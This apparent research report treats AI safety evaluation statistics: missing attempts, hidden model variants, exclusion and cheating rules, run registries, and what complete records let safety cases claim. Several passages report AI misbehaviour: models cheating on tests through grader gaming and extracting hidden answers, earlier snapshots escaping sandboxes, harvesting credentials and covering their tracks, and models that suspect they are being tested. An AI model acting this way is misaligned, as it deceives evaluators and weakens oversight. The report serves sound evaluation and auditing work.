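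The risk over many tries, where a try is one attempt at one milestone, depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run could begin at B − 3 places in B tries, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. That stays below 1% for up to 169 tries, and a more exact computer calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record shows a risk below 1% for only ten tries.

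The gap widens with the number of tries. To certify that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing within a million tries, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed milestone runs if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none. An agent that can save its work or leave notes for its next attempt is therefore much harder to certify.

The calculation requires the agent to pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts or other routes. Its chance of passing each one must never exceed the chance measured in the test, whatever has happened before, so the calculation does not apply to an agent that learns from its failures. The prepared states must also be at least as favourable to the agent as the states it would reach by itself, but the milestone tests cannot establish that they are.

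The calculation can also be wrong if successes at different milestones share a cause. Suppose the agent happens on a strategy that passes every milestone in 8.8% of campaigns, and passes none in the rest. Each milestone tested from a fresh start would have a success rate of 8.8%, which is compatible with the 40 failures. The chance of completing the task would also be 8.8%, over 1,400 times the model's upper limit of 0.006% for one complete run.

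*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested how well milestones predict complete runs on ten tasks, chosen because each step depended on the one before. Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 runs from each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone interval did not contain the observed success rate on one task. When any correct final answer counted, as it would for a real user or attacker, the estimates were too low and the interval did not contain the observed rate on seven tasks. The agents often reached the answer without passing the prescribed milestones, so on a dangerous task this method would underestimate the agent's capability.

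## What can be inferred when some attempts are missing from the record?

Suppose a developer registers 1,000 attempts at a safety evaluation in advance, then releases the results of only 900, nine of which were failures. The failure rate among the released attempts is 1.0%. The rate over all 1,000 would be 0.9% if the 100 missing attempts were all safe, and 10.9% (109 in 1,000) if they were all failures. The actual rate must lie within this range, regardless of why the attempts are missing.

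### Worst-case bounds

If N attempts were registered, m are missing, and x of the released attempts failed, the failure rate over all N attempts lies between x/N and (x + m)/N. The width of this range is m/N, the share of attempts that are missing, so a larger evaluation doesn't narrow it if the same share is missing.

These bounds describe only the 1,000 attempts, so a claim about future attempts also has to allow for sampling noise. If attempts are independent, 109 failures in 1,000 give an exact 95% upper bound of about 12.7%. If the missing attempts were a random selection, a reader could ignore them and use nine failures in 900, which gives a bound of 1.7%. The 11-point difference comes from not knowing why the attempts are missing.

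A reader can also calculate how many of the missing attempts would have to be failures to change the conclusion. The developer's claim of a failure rate below 3% would be false for this record only if at least 21 of the missing attempts failed, a rate of 21% compared with 1% among the rest. A power cut is unlikely to cause such a large difference, but a person who read the results before deciding which to release could easily cause it.

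Some claims can't be confirmed if even one attempt is missing. If a developer registers 1,000 attempts and releases 999 without a failure, the failure rate across all 1,000 is at most 0.1%, but nobody outside the developer can confirm that there were no failures.

Without a registered total, the bounds can't be calculated, because the 900 released attempts might be all the attempts or only a tenth of them. If the developer made 9,000 attempts, the failure rate could be anything from 0.1% to 90.1%, and a larger total would widen the range.

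### How many hidden variants can a published lead survive?

When a company publishes one model's score on a leaderboard, readers usually don't know how many variants it tested privately. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants there would have to be before a model's published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence. The answer depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, because stronger correlation shrinks the winner's curse.

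The calculation has five steps:

1. Assume that the company tested k variants and that each is exactly as good as the rival. If none is truly better, this is the case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead.
2. Split the luck in each variant's lead into a part G that all the leads share, which includes the rival's own luck, and a part that belongs to that variant alone. For a given G, the chance that one variant's lead stays below m is Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores. The chance that all k leads stay below m is the kth power of this.
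3. Subtract that from 1 and average over G. The result is the chance that the best variant leads by more than m through luck alone: E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ].
4. Find the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%.
5. Repeat for other values of ρ and plot the results. This plot is the *sensitivity curve*.

Here m is in standard deviations of a single model's score. G follows a normal distribution with variance 1 + ρ − 2r, where r is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. If the curve gives 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is still good evidence after up to 17 hidden variants, provided every pair of variants has at least that correlation. It would not be good evidence after 27.

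The table uses 27 variants because *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed that number to Meta. A lead of 1.645 standard errors is enough if there are no hidden variants. The last column applies the method to the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which led its nearest rival by 2.61 standard errors.

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Lead needed with 27 hidden variants (standard errors) | Independent variants with the same effect | Hidden variants the top model's lead survives |
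|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 30 |

So 27 correlated variants can have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. The last column is stricter than the second because it also allows for errors in the estimated standard error and in the estimated correlation with the rival. The top model's lead holds up against 27 hidden variants only if the correlation between them is at least about 0.85. Yang and Chen measured minimum correlations on comparable scores among families of public models, and the highest was 0.79, but a company's private variants may be more strongly correlated.

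The method uses the lowest correlation rather than the average because one unusual variant gives the company another real chance of a lucky score, even if all the others are near copies of each other.

An auditor can also easily use the wrong correlation. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the variants' answers correlated at about 0.9 across all the questions in two tests, but their overall scores, which weighted the two tests equally, correlated at only 0.46. One test had 14,042 questions and the other 1,319, so the smaller test produced 91% of the chance variation in the overall score, and the variants agreed less on that test. When Yang and Chen also treated the larger test's 57 subjects as a random sample of possible subjects, the correlation rose to 0.92. An auditor therefore has to decide what to estimate before choosing a correlation.

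Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 claims from the same leaderboard that a model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. For 391 of the claims, the lead was too small relative to ordinary noise to be significant even without a correction for hidden variants, so hidden selection could have undermined only the other three. None of those three passed with 27 hidden variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56, although in one case the method did not apply and a Bonferroni correction still supported the lead.

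The number 27 is an assumption borrowed from a different site. In the leaderboard's public history, organisations averaged six submissions each and only 3.2% made 27 or more, but that history doesn't show how many private tests came before each submission. The method's guarantee also holds only if the company fixed its list of variants in advance, rather than building new ones in response to benchmark scores. The calculation relies on bell curves, which fit safety test results poorly when failures are rare.

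Yang and Chen compare their curve to the "file-drawer number" that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979. This is how many unpublished studies, with an average result of zero, would make a published finding statistically insignificant. Suppose five published studies each found an effect two standard errors above zero. Their combined result is 10/√5, or 4.5 standard errors. With X hidden studies averaging zero, it becomes 10/√(5 + X), which stays above the one-sided 5% significance threshold of 1.645 until X exceeds 31. Rosenthal's number is too high if researchers hid studies because the results were unfavourable, since the hidden results would then average less than zero. Yang and Chen avoid this problem by assuming that the company kept only its best result.

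### Which attempts may a team exclude?

Many attempts go missing without any intent to mislead, because programs crash, attempts run out of time, tools return errors, or sometimes the test environment reveals an answer. Excluding such attempts does not bias the results if the reason is unrelated to how they would have ended. That is plausible for a power cut but much less so for a timeout.

Suppose the model in the worked example behaves safely on 350 of its 500 tasks and unsafely on 150. Unsafe attempts take longer because the agent searches through medical records, so 40% of them time out, compared with 10% of safe attempts. If the team drops all 95 timeouts, 315 safe and 90 unsafe attempts remain, and the measured safe rate rises from 70% to 77.8%. Rerunning the timed-out tasks until they finish would bias the result almost as much, giving an average safe rate of about 77%.

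The worst-case bounds for this record are 63% and 82%. The team can narrow them by reading the logs, because an agent that opened the records before its time ran out has failed the task. If the logs show this for 45 of the 95 timeouts, the range shrinks to 63–73%.

Whether to exclude an attempt because of a fault also depends on the estimand. If real users would run into the same broken tool, the attempt belongs in an estimate of how the system behaves in practice, but not in an estimate of what the model could do with working tools. The team should write its exclusion rules before the run, apply them without looking at the scores, and report how many attempts each rule removed for each model.

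Cheating is harder to deal with. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

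METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
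| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

When a model cheats, evaluators don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly, so that result is missing from any estimate of honest ability. The first and last rows of the table therefore work like worst-case bounds. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, so it isn't a neutral compromise. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people a day at most, so even the 71-hour figure is an extrapolation.

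The choice of rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer reports that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

METR's usual rule makes sense for a claim about useful work, since a customer gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests. It is less suitable for a claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because finding a bug in the test environment takes skill that an attacker could use elsewhere.

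An evaluator needs transcripts of the attempts to apply any rule about cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts it had kept from earlier evaluations. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. Solution contamination produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming produced one in at least 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software flaws. GPT-4o, for example, crashed a server by flooding it with random data instead of using the intended flaw.

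These rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. They are also averages, and the models differ widely. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks by gaming the tests, and found no such cases among the other four models. Correcting the record would lower o4-mini's score by about one percentage point and leave the other scores unchanged. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. They don't affect a capability score, which already counts them as failures, but they matter for a claim that a model follows rules. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the rates may now be much higher.

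### What "every completed run" leaves out

AISI's December statement that both Astra models solved its simulated network in "every completed run" doesn't include the number of incomplete runs or the reasons for them. It would be true of a model that completed only one run out of a hundred and solved the network in that run. It would also be true by definition if "completed" meant that the attack had succeeded.

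The EconoTimes counts in the opening section are enough to answer most of this question, because only one run was lost, to an infrastructure fault. If several runs had instead reached a time limit, the phrase would have been misleading, because slow runs are more likely to be unsuccessful.

AISI had worded its April result for an easier simulated network more clearly. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all 10. Readers could see both the number of attempts and what happened in the unsuccessful ones.

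According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start in the December runs. If the error affected all 12 runs, excluding every contaminated run would have left no results. It is more useful to keep such runs and limit the claim to attackers who already have the access the error provided. Measuring how much the error helped would require new runs without it.

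### What each kind of record reveals

Researchers have proposed several ways to make missing attempts visible, and each would reveal something different about the 1,000 attempts in the opening example.

A *preregistration* is a dated plan that the team files before the evaluation. It would show that the developer intended to make 1,000 attempts, how it meant to score them, and which ones it would exclude, but not whether it followed the plan. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, preregistered its inclusion and exclusion criteria and lists its departures from the plan, so readers can judge each change. However, it mentions only that the plan was filed before the paper was posted, and a plan offers much better protection if it also comes before the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on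 how AI affects people's performance, warns that studies often under-report or omit changes to their analysis plans.

Automatic logs record what happened in each attempt, including timeouts and cheating. They matter most for models that outsiders can use only through a company's service, because only the company can inspect the model itself. But whoever keeps the logs can delete entries. If the software numbers each attempt as it starts and immediately sends that number to an outside body, a deleted attempt leaves a gap that the developer can't hide by renumbering.

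Reporting standards govern what a developer publishes. The best developed for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, a checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results under alternative conditions. They also ask what findings would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered these in advance. The summary checklist has no separate item for discarded attempts, so in the opening example a report could describe the 900 released attempts in full and meet most of the criteria without mentioning the other 100. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation.

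*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects public results and combines information about each benchmark, model and run in one record. The cards flag missing settings, such as temperature, and disagreements between sources. They can't flag a score that nobody published, and they leave plans and pilot runs to separate preregistration systems. PREP-eval, a protocol that Carro and colleagues drafted in 2025, combines preregistration with reporting, which would let readers compare the plan with the results. NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance that the Princeton researchers commented on, can describe good practice, but guidance alone doesn't give outsiders a list of runs.

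That list would come from a *run registry*, where evaluators enter each run before it starts and add the result afterwards. Only a registry would show directly that 1,000 attempts began and that 100 have no result, which the worst-case bounds require. Medicine has long used registries for clinical trials. Yang and Chen similarly suggest that leaderboard operators ask each company to state how many variants it tested and to provide evidence that it fixed the list of variants before seeing any benchmark scores. They caution that a declared number does not prove that the company followed this procedure.

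A registry works best when the evaluator controls access to the test. If AISI keeps a simulated network on its own computers, nobody can attack it without AISI knowing. But anyone can download a public benchmark, so a company could run it privately 50 times and register only the fifty-first run.

### How complete are published reports?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but the best-documented test in each report met fewer. That test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

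None of the three met the other seven criteria, which included fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show how much developers disclosed by default rather than whether they comply with a standard. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time, and other companies disclosed less.

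One of their cases shows how a single missing condition can hide a difference between models. In the o3 report, the model scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's creators later ran both models in a harder format that required selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader with only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

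Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results in much less depth. Their collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 reported results.

- At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.
- For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's resources were missing every time.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the cards call for.
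- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- No record contained a link to a preregistration.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field for preregistration links belongs to the new format and may be empty because nobody has had a reason to fill it in. The missing settings are stronger evidence. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

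When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Selective reporting could explain some of these differences, but so could different settings or ordinary noise, which the threshold does not account for.

Neither audit could count unreported attempts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

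### Objections to recording every attempt

Developers write their reports under severe time pressure, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, and reading every transcript of a large agent evaluation would take months. Recording every attempt takes much less work, because software can automatically log the time, configuration, item and outcome, which are enough for the worst-case bounds. Reviewers can then spend their time on attempts that ended abnormally and on a sample of the rest. CAISI's search also shows that reviewers can use old transcripts to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the evaluation.

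Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a transcript about a pathogen could help someone misuse it. A count of attempts, exclusions and failures carries much less risk, although the number of model variants might reveal something about a company's plans. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors have secure access to confidential material. The public would see a redacted report, and the company's board and sometimes regulators would see the full version.

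Such a statement is worth little if the developer can block an unfavourable one. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An auditor's contract should at least guarantee the right to publish the number of attempts and the number withheld.

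Researchers may also worry that a registry would discourage exploration. They need to try odd prompts and fix broken tools without defending every failure in public. A registry can let them label a run as exploratory, as long as they choose the label before the run starts. Otherwise they could relabel a disappointing final test as exploratory. Exploratory runs stay out of the final estimate but remain in the count, because readers need to know how much tuning took place on the same items. Plans can also be flexible. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, without promising to follow it mechanically.

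The hardest problem is that a developer can change the number of attempts by changing what it calls an attempt. Suppose the software in the worked example checks each result and, if the model behaved unsafely, restarts the task up to twice and logs only the last try. The log shows one attempt per task and no gaps. The recorded safe rate is 93.7%, even though the model behaves safely in only 70% of its tries. That figure would be fair if the product had the same check and could undo the harm from the first try, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record.

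A registry can make leaving out attempts harder by counting an attempt from the first request that the software sends to the model for an item. Every restart then counts as a new attempt, and a run that someone stops early because it is going badly still counts. An auditor can compare the registered attempts with the computing time charged to the evaluation. If the attempts account for only half of that time, the developer should explain how the rest was used.

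## How does a complete record change what a safety case can claim?

A complete record lets readers check whether a developer's other runs had similar results to the one it reported, which they would otherwise have to assume. The safety case still depends on assumptions that the record doesn't let them check. A safety case uses evidence, here the recorded attempts, to support a *claim*, such as that an agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 2% of attempts. For the attempts to support that claim, the test tasks must resemble the ones customers will set, the scorer must recognise harm, the tested model must be the one customers get, and it must behave the same way outside a test.

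### Where a test result enters the argument

Test results often support only one branch of a long argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) sets out eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four claims support it, concerning earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. More attempts at existing tests could strengthen the alignment assessment, but would do little to support Claim 7, which is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

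An evaluator can prevent some misuse of its results by naming the claims it tested. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) named two claims, both about whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. It also said it had not assessed the model's alignment, so nobody can fairly cite the evaluation as evidence that the model is well behaved.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that readers need to see what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, which safeguards were active, and what rule turned the result into a verdict. A log of attempts can supply all of these except the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what results would have crossed it. Without an answer, a reader who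 had every score still couldn't tell whether the claim follows.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 contains three kinds of safety claim. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It reported that the model tried to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It also judged that the model's chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of Claude Mythos 5.

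One genuine success refutes a claim that a model cannot do something, so the highest result matters more than the average. In red-team exercises for Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic based its conclusion partly on no expert having rated any model's help as comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Readers can rely on that only if the record includes every rating, because a single discarded 4 would undermine it.

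The record also shows how hard the testers tried and whether their tasks were hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need harder tasks to do so. Publishing every attempt at the 38 tasks would not have supplied that limit. METR still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on its tests, past trends and information from Anthropic.

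A complete record matters most when the developer bears the burden of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for weapons development, but it could not rule that out. Under that rule, one unexplained high score is enough to keep the protections in place, even if the other scores are low.

### Claims that harm is rare

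When a safety case claims that a model *rarely* causes harm, a complete record provides the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, so readers can calculate the failure rate. A rate below 0.01% still allows up to 100 incidents in a million responses, and it includes only the incidents that monitoring detected.

Some of the relevant failures may come from tests with another purpose. AISI describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. A sensible exclusion rule would remove this attempt from the model's hacking score, because the broken task can't measure hacking ability. But the attempt may be the most important one in the record for a claim about how often the model oversteps its limits. Similarly, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment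 risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that files its logs separately by test could easily miss such evidence.

### Claims that an update made things no worse

A claim that a new model is no worse than an old one needs a complete record for both. If a developer compares the new model's average run with the old model's worst run, the update will look like an improvement even when nothing has changed.

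The Opus 4 card reports that, with stricter protections, the model gave harmless responses to 98.76% (±0.27) of plainly harmful requests, against 98.96% (±0.22) for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic described the new score as well within the older model's margin of error. If these are 95% margins and the scores are independent, the change in the harmless response rate could range from a fall of 0.55 points to a rise of 0.15. Sonnet 3.7 gave harmful responses to 1.04% of the requests, so the data are compatible with Opus 4 giving about 50% more harmful responses. Opus 4 would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point but fail one with a margin of 0.3. A reader who had the marks for each request could pair the two models' responses and probably narrow the interval.

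The record should also include results from older versions of the test. In September, Anthropic published scores from both the old and the updated software for a virology test. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 with the old software (59% to 56%) but lower with the new (55% to 59%). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and its July claim that Opus 5 was no riskier relied on other evidence too. But if it had published only the new scores, readers might have taken this test as support for the claim.

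### A claim of less than 2%, before and after

Suppose a developer claims that its agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 2% of attempts. It reports one run of 500 tasks with two failures. The observed rate is 0.4% and the exact 95% upper bound is about 1.3%, so the run seems to support the claim.

The complete record contains 20 runs, five with each of four prompt templates, all on the same 500 tasks. The reported run used template A.

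| Template | Failures | Attempts | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2,500 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| B | 20 | 2,500 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| C | 25 | 2,500 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| D | 65 | 2,500 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| All four | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The bounds assume a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, so if one attempt fails, another will fail about half the time. With five attempts per task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 2,500 attempts with template D are equivalent to about 833 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.026 × 0.974/833), or 0.55 points, and the upper bound is 2.6 + 1.645 × 0.55, or 3.5%.

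The average over all four templates uses 20 attempts per task. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the 10,000 attempts are equivalent to only about 952 independent ones. The standard error is 0.35 points, which gives the bound of 1.8%. This calculation assumes that attempts at the same task are equally correlated whether or not they share a template, which is the cautious choice. Ignoring the correlation would give a bound of 1.4%.

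The claim therefore holds on average, but only narrowly. The bell-curve approximation is rough when failures are rare, and the exact formula gives a bound of 1.96% for 952 independent attempts.

For template D, the developer has not shown that the rate is below 2%. It has not shown that the rate is above 2% either, because the lower bound is about 1.7%. More tasks would narrow the range, but if the true rate is near 2.6%, they will confirm that it is above 2%.

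The reported run had two failures, exactly the average for template A, so it was not a lucky one. The developer misled readers by leaving out template D. For template A alone, the complete record strengthens the claim, because five runs lower the upper bound from about 1.3% to 0.8%, or 1.0% by the exact formula.

An accurate version of the claim would be: "On tasks like these 500, the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 2% of attempts, averaged over four templates with equal weight. We have not shown a rate below 2% for template D alone, where it may be as high as 3.5%."

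The claim depends on averaging the four templates equally. If 40% of customers' tasks used template D and the rest were split evenly, the average rate would be about 1.5% and its upper bound about 2.1%, so the claim would fail. It would also fail if customers wrote their own prompts and the four templates were a random draw from the possible wordings. With four templates whose rates differ so much, the upper bound for the average wording would be about 2.3%, and that estimate is rough.

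The developer could withdraw template D and make the claim for the other three. Because it would choose them after seeing the results, it should correct for having tested four. All three stay below 2% with Holm's procedure, even using the exact formula. The developer could instead fix the agent's behaviour under template D, which would require new attempts, preferably on new tasks. The correlation makes the fix easier to plan, because the 120 failures must come from a fairly small number of tasks that someone can read through.

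A developer that wants a single verdict can base it on the condition with the worst result. As Samadi recounts, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's persuasive ability found low risk for voice and marginally medium risk for text. OpenAI rated the model medium risk overall.

### Are earlier snapshots evidence about the released model?

Developers save copies of a model during training, called *snapshots* or checkpoints, and test many of them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic generally repeated all its evaluations on several snapshots with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic compiled every score from every snapshot into a report for its chief executive, its board and others involved in the release decision. The public system card mainly gave the final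 model's scores, so the public saw a narrower record than the people who approved the release.

The 2026 cards follow a similar practice. In July and September, Anthropic published scores from the final snapshot unless it said otherwise, and judged risk from the release candidate and the trend during training. It stated this rule in the introductory part of those cards, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes to that part in the November card for Mythos 5.2.

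An important exception in the September card is that Anthropic took several biology test scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because the final model's refusals would have lowered its scores. The experts in its red-team exercises also generally used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic describes as "representative". This conflicts with the statement in the card's summary that all the evaluations in that section used the final snapshot.

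According to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but, for simplicity, published results for only two. SecureBio was told that one was the representative launch candidate, and the other was a version of the same checkpoint without trained refusals. Selecting a checkpoint because it is closest to the released model avoids the bias that comes from selecting by score. However, readers still can't see whether another checkpoint did better, and they have to trust that the launch candidate was representative.

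Outside evaluators often have to work with an early snapshot. METR's (2026) evaluation of Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, contains observations from 23 September about what METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Evaluators may also see more than the public. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, while the capabilities chapter of the public card covers about 40 (METR, 2026).

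Whether an earlier snapshot's results count as evidence depends on the claim. They matter a great deal for a claim that a model cannot do something, because later safety training may teach a model to refuse without removing the skill. SecureBio's launch candidate refused outright to design genetic sequences that evade the screening used by DNA suppliers, but the version without refusals set a new high score on the same task. Taking the highest score from any snapshot is therefore a sensible precaution, even though the winner's curse will make that score somewhat too high.

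When the claim is that harm is rare, an earlier snapshot's attempts don't count towards the released model's rate, just as attempts made before a repair don't. But the earlier snapshot's failures show what to test again. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions escaped from sandboxes, collected login credentials and covered up what they had done, and that such behaviour was much rarer in the final model. That history is a good reason to give the final model many more attempts in those situations.

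A developer who calls an earlier snapshot "representative" of the released model can test that claim by running both on a sample of the same items and setting a margin for how far their scores may differ. The margin may need to be small. On one virology task, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. If that score came from the earlier snapshot, a drop of 0.02 would put the released model below that threshold.

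### Errors that a complete record cannot repair

*Unrepresentative tasks.* In the hypothetical case, the bound of 1.8% applies only to tasks like the 500 in the test. Suppose 3% of customers' tasks are of a kind the test left out, and the agent causes harm in a tenth of them. The overall rate could then reach 2%, and more runs on the same 500 tasks would never reveal it. If the agent always caused harm on the missing kind, the rate could reach 2% even if only 0.3% of tasks were of that kind.

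If the scorer misses some harmful actions, it misses them in every run. Logging more verdicts does not correct this unless someone checks the scorer. The claim of less than 2% holds only if the scorer catches at least 89% of harmful actions, because 1.78% divided by 0.89 is 2%. AISI checked its automatic detector of cheating against examples people had found by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds. Complete transcripts let someone rescore the attempts later.

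Even a complete record can understate a model's capabilities if elicitation was weak. Ten thousand attempts with a poor prompt mostly show what the model does with that prompt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Samadi describes it, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound because better tools and methods may later elicit more capability. Removing refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, although the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

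A record describes only the configurations that the developer tested, but products change after release. In the hypothetical case, a different template alone raised the failure rate more than sixfold. Safeguards can matter as much as the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 blocks more requests about biology and hacking, so a reassuring result for Fable 5.1 in those areas may not apply to Mythos 5.1.

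Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In tests for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's measure is narrower. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly suspicion of a test is present and connected to what the model does. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the suspicion to a concrete choice.

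In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 conversations had such a score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check, or take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

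The size of the effect could decide whether the hypothetical claim is true. Suppose suspicion shaped the agent's choices in 43% of attempts and prevented every harmful action in them. All 120 failures in the 10,000 attempts would then come from the other 57%, where the failure rate would be 2.1% instead of the overall 1.2%. If suspicion did the same in 96% of attempts, the failure rate in the remaining 4% would be 30%. Nothing shows that any current model behaves like this, but the same 120 failures would be consistent with all three rates.

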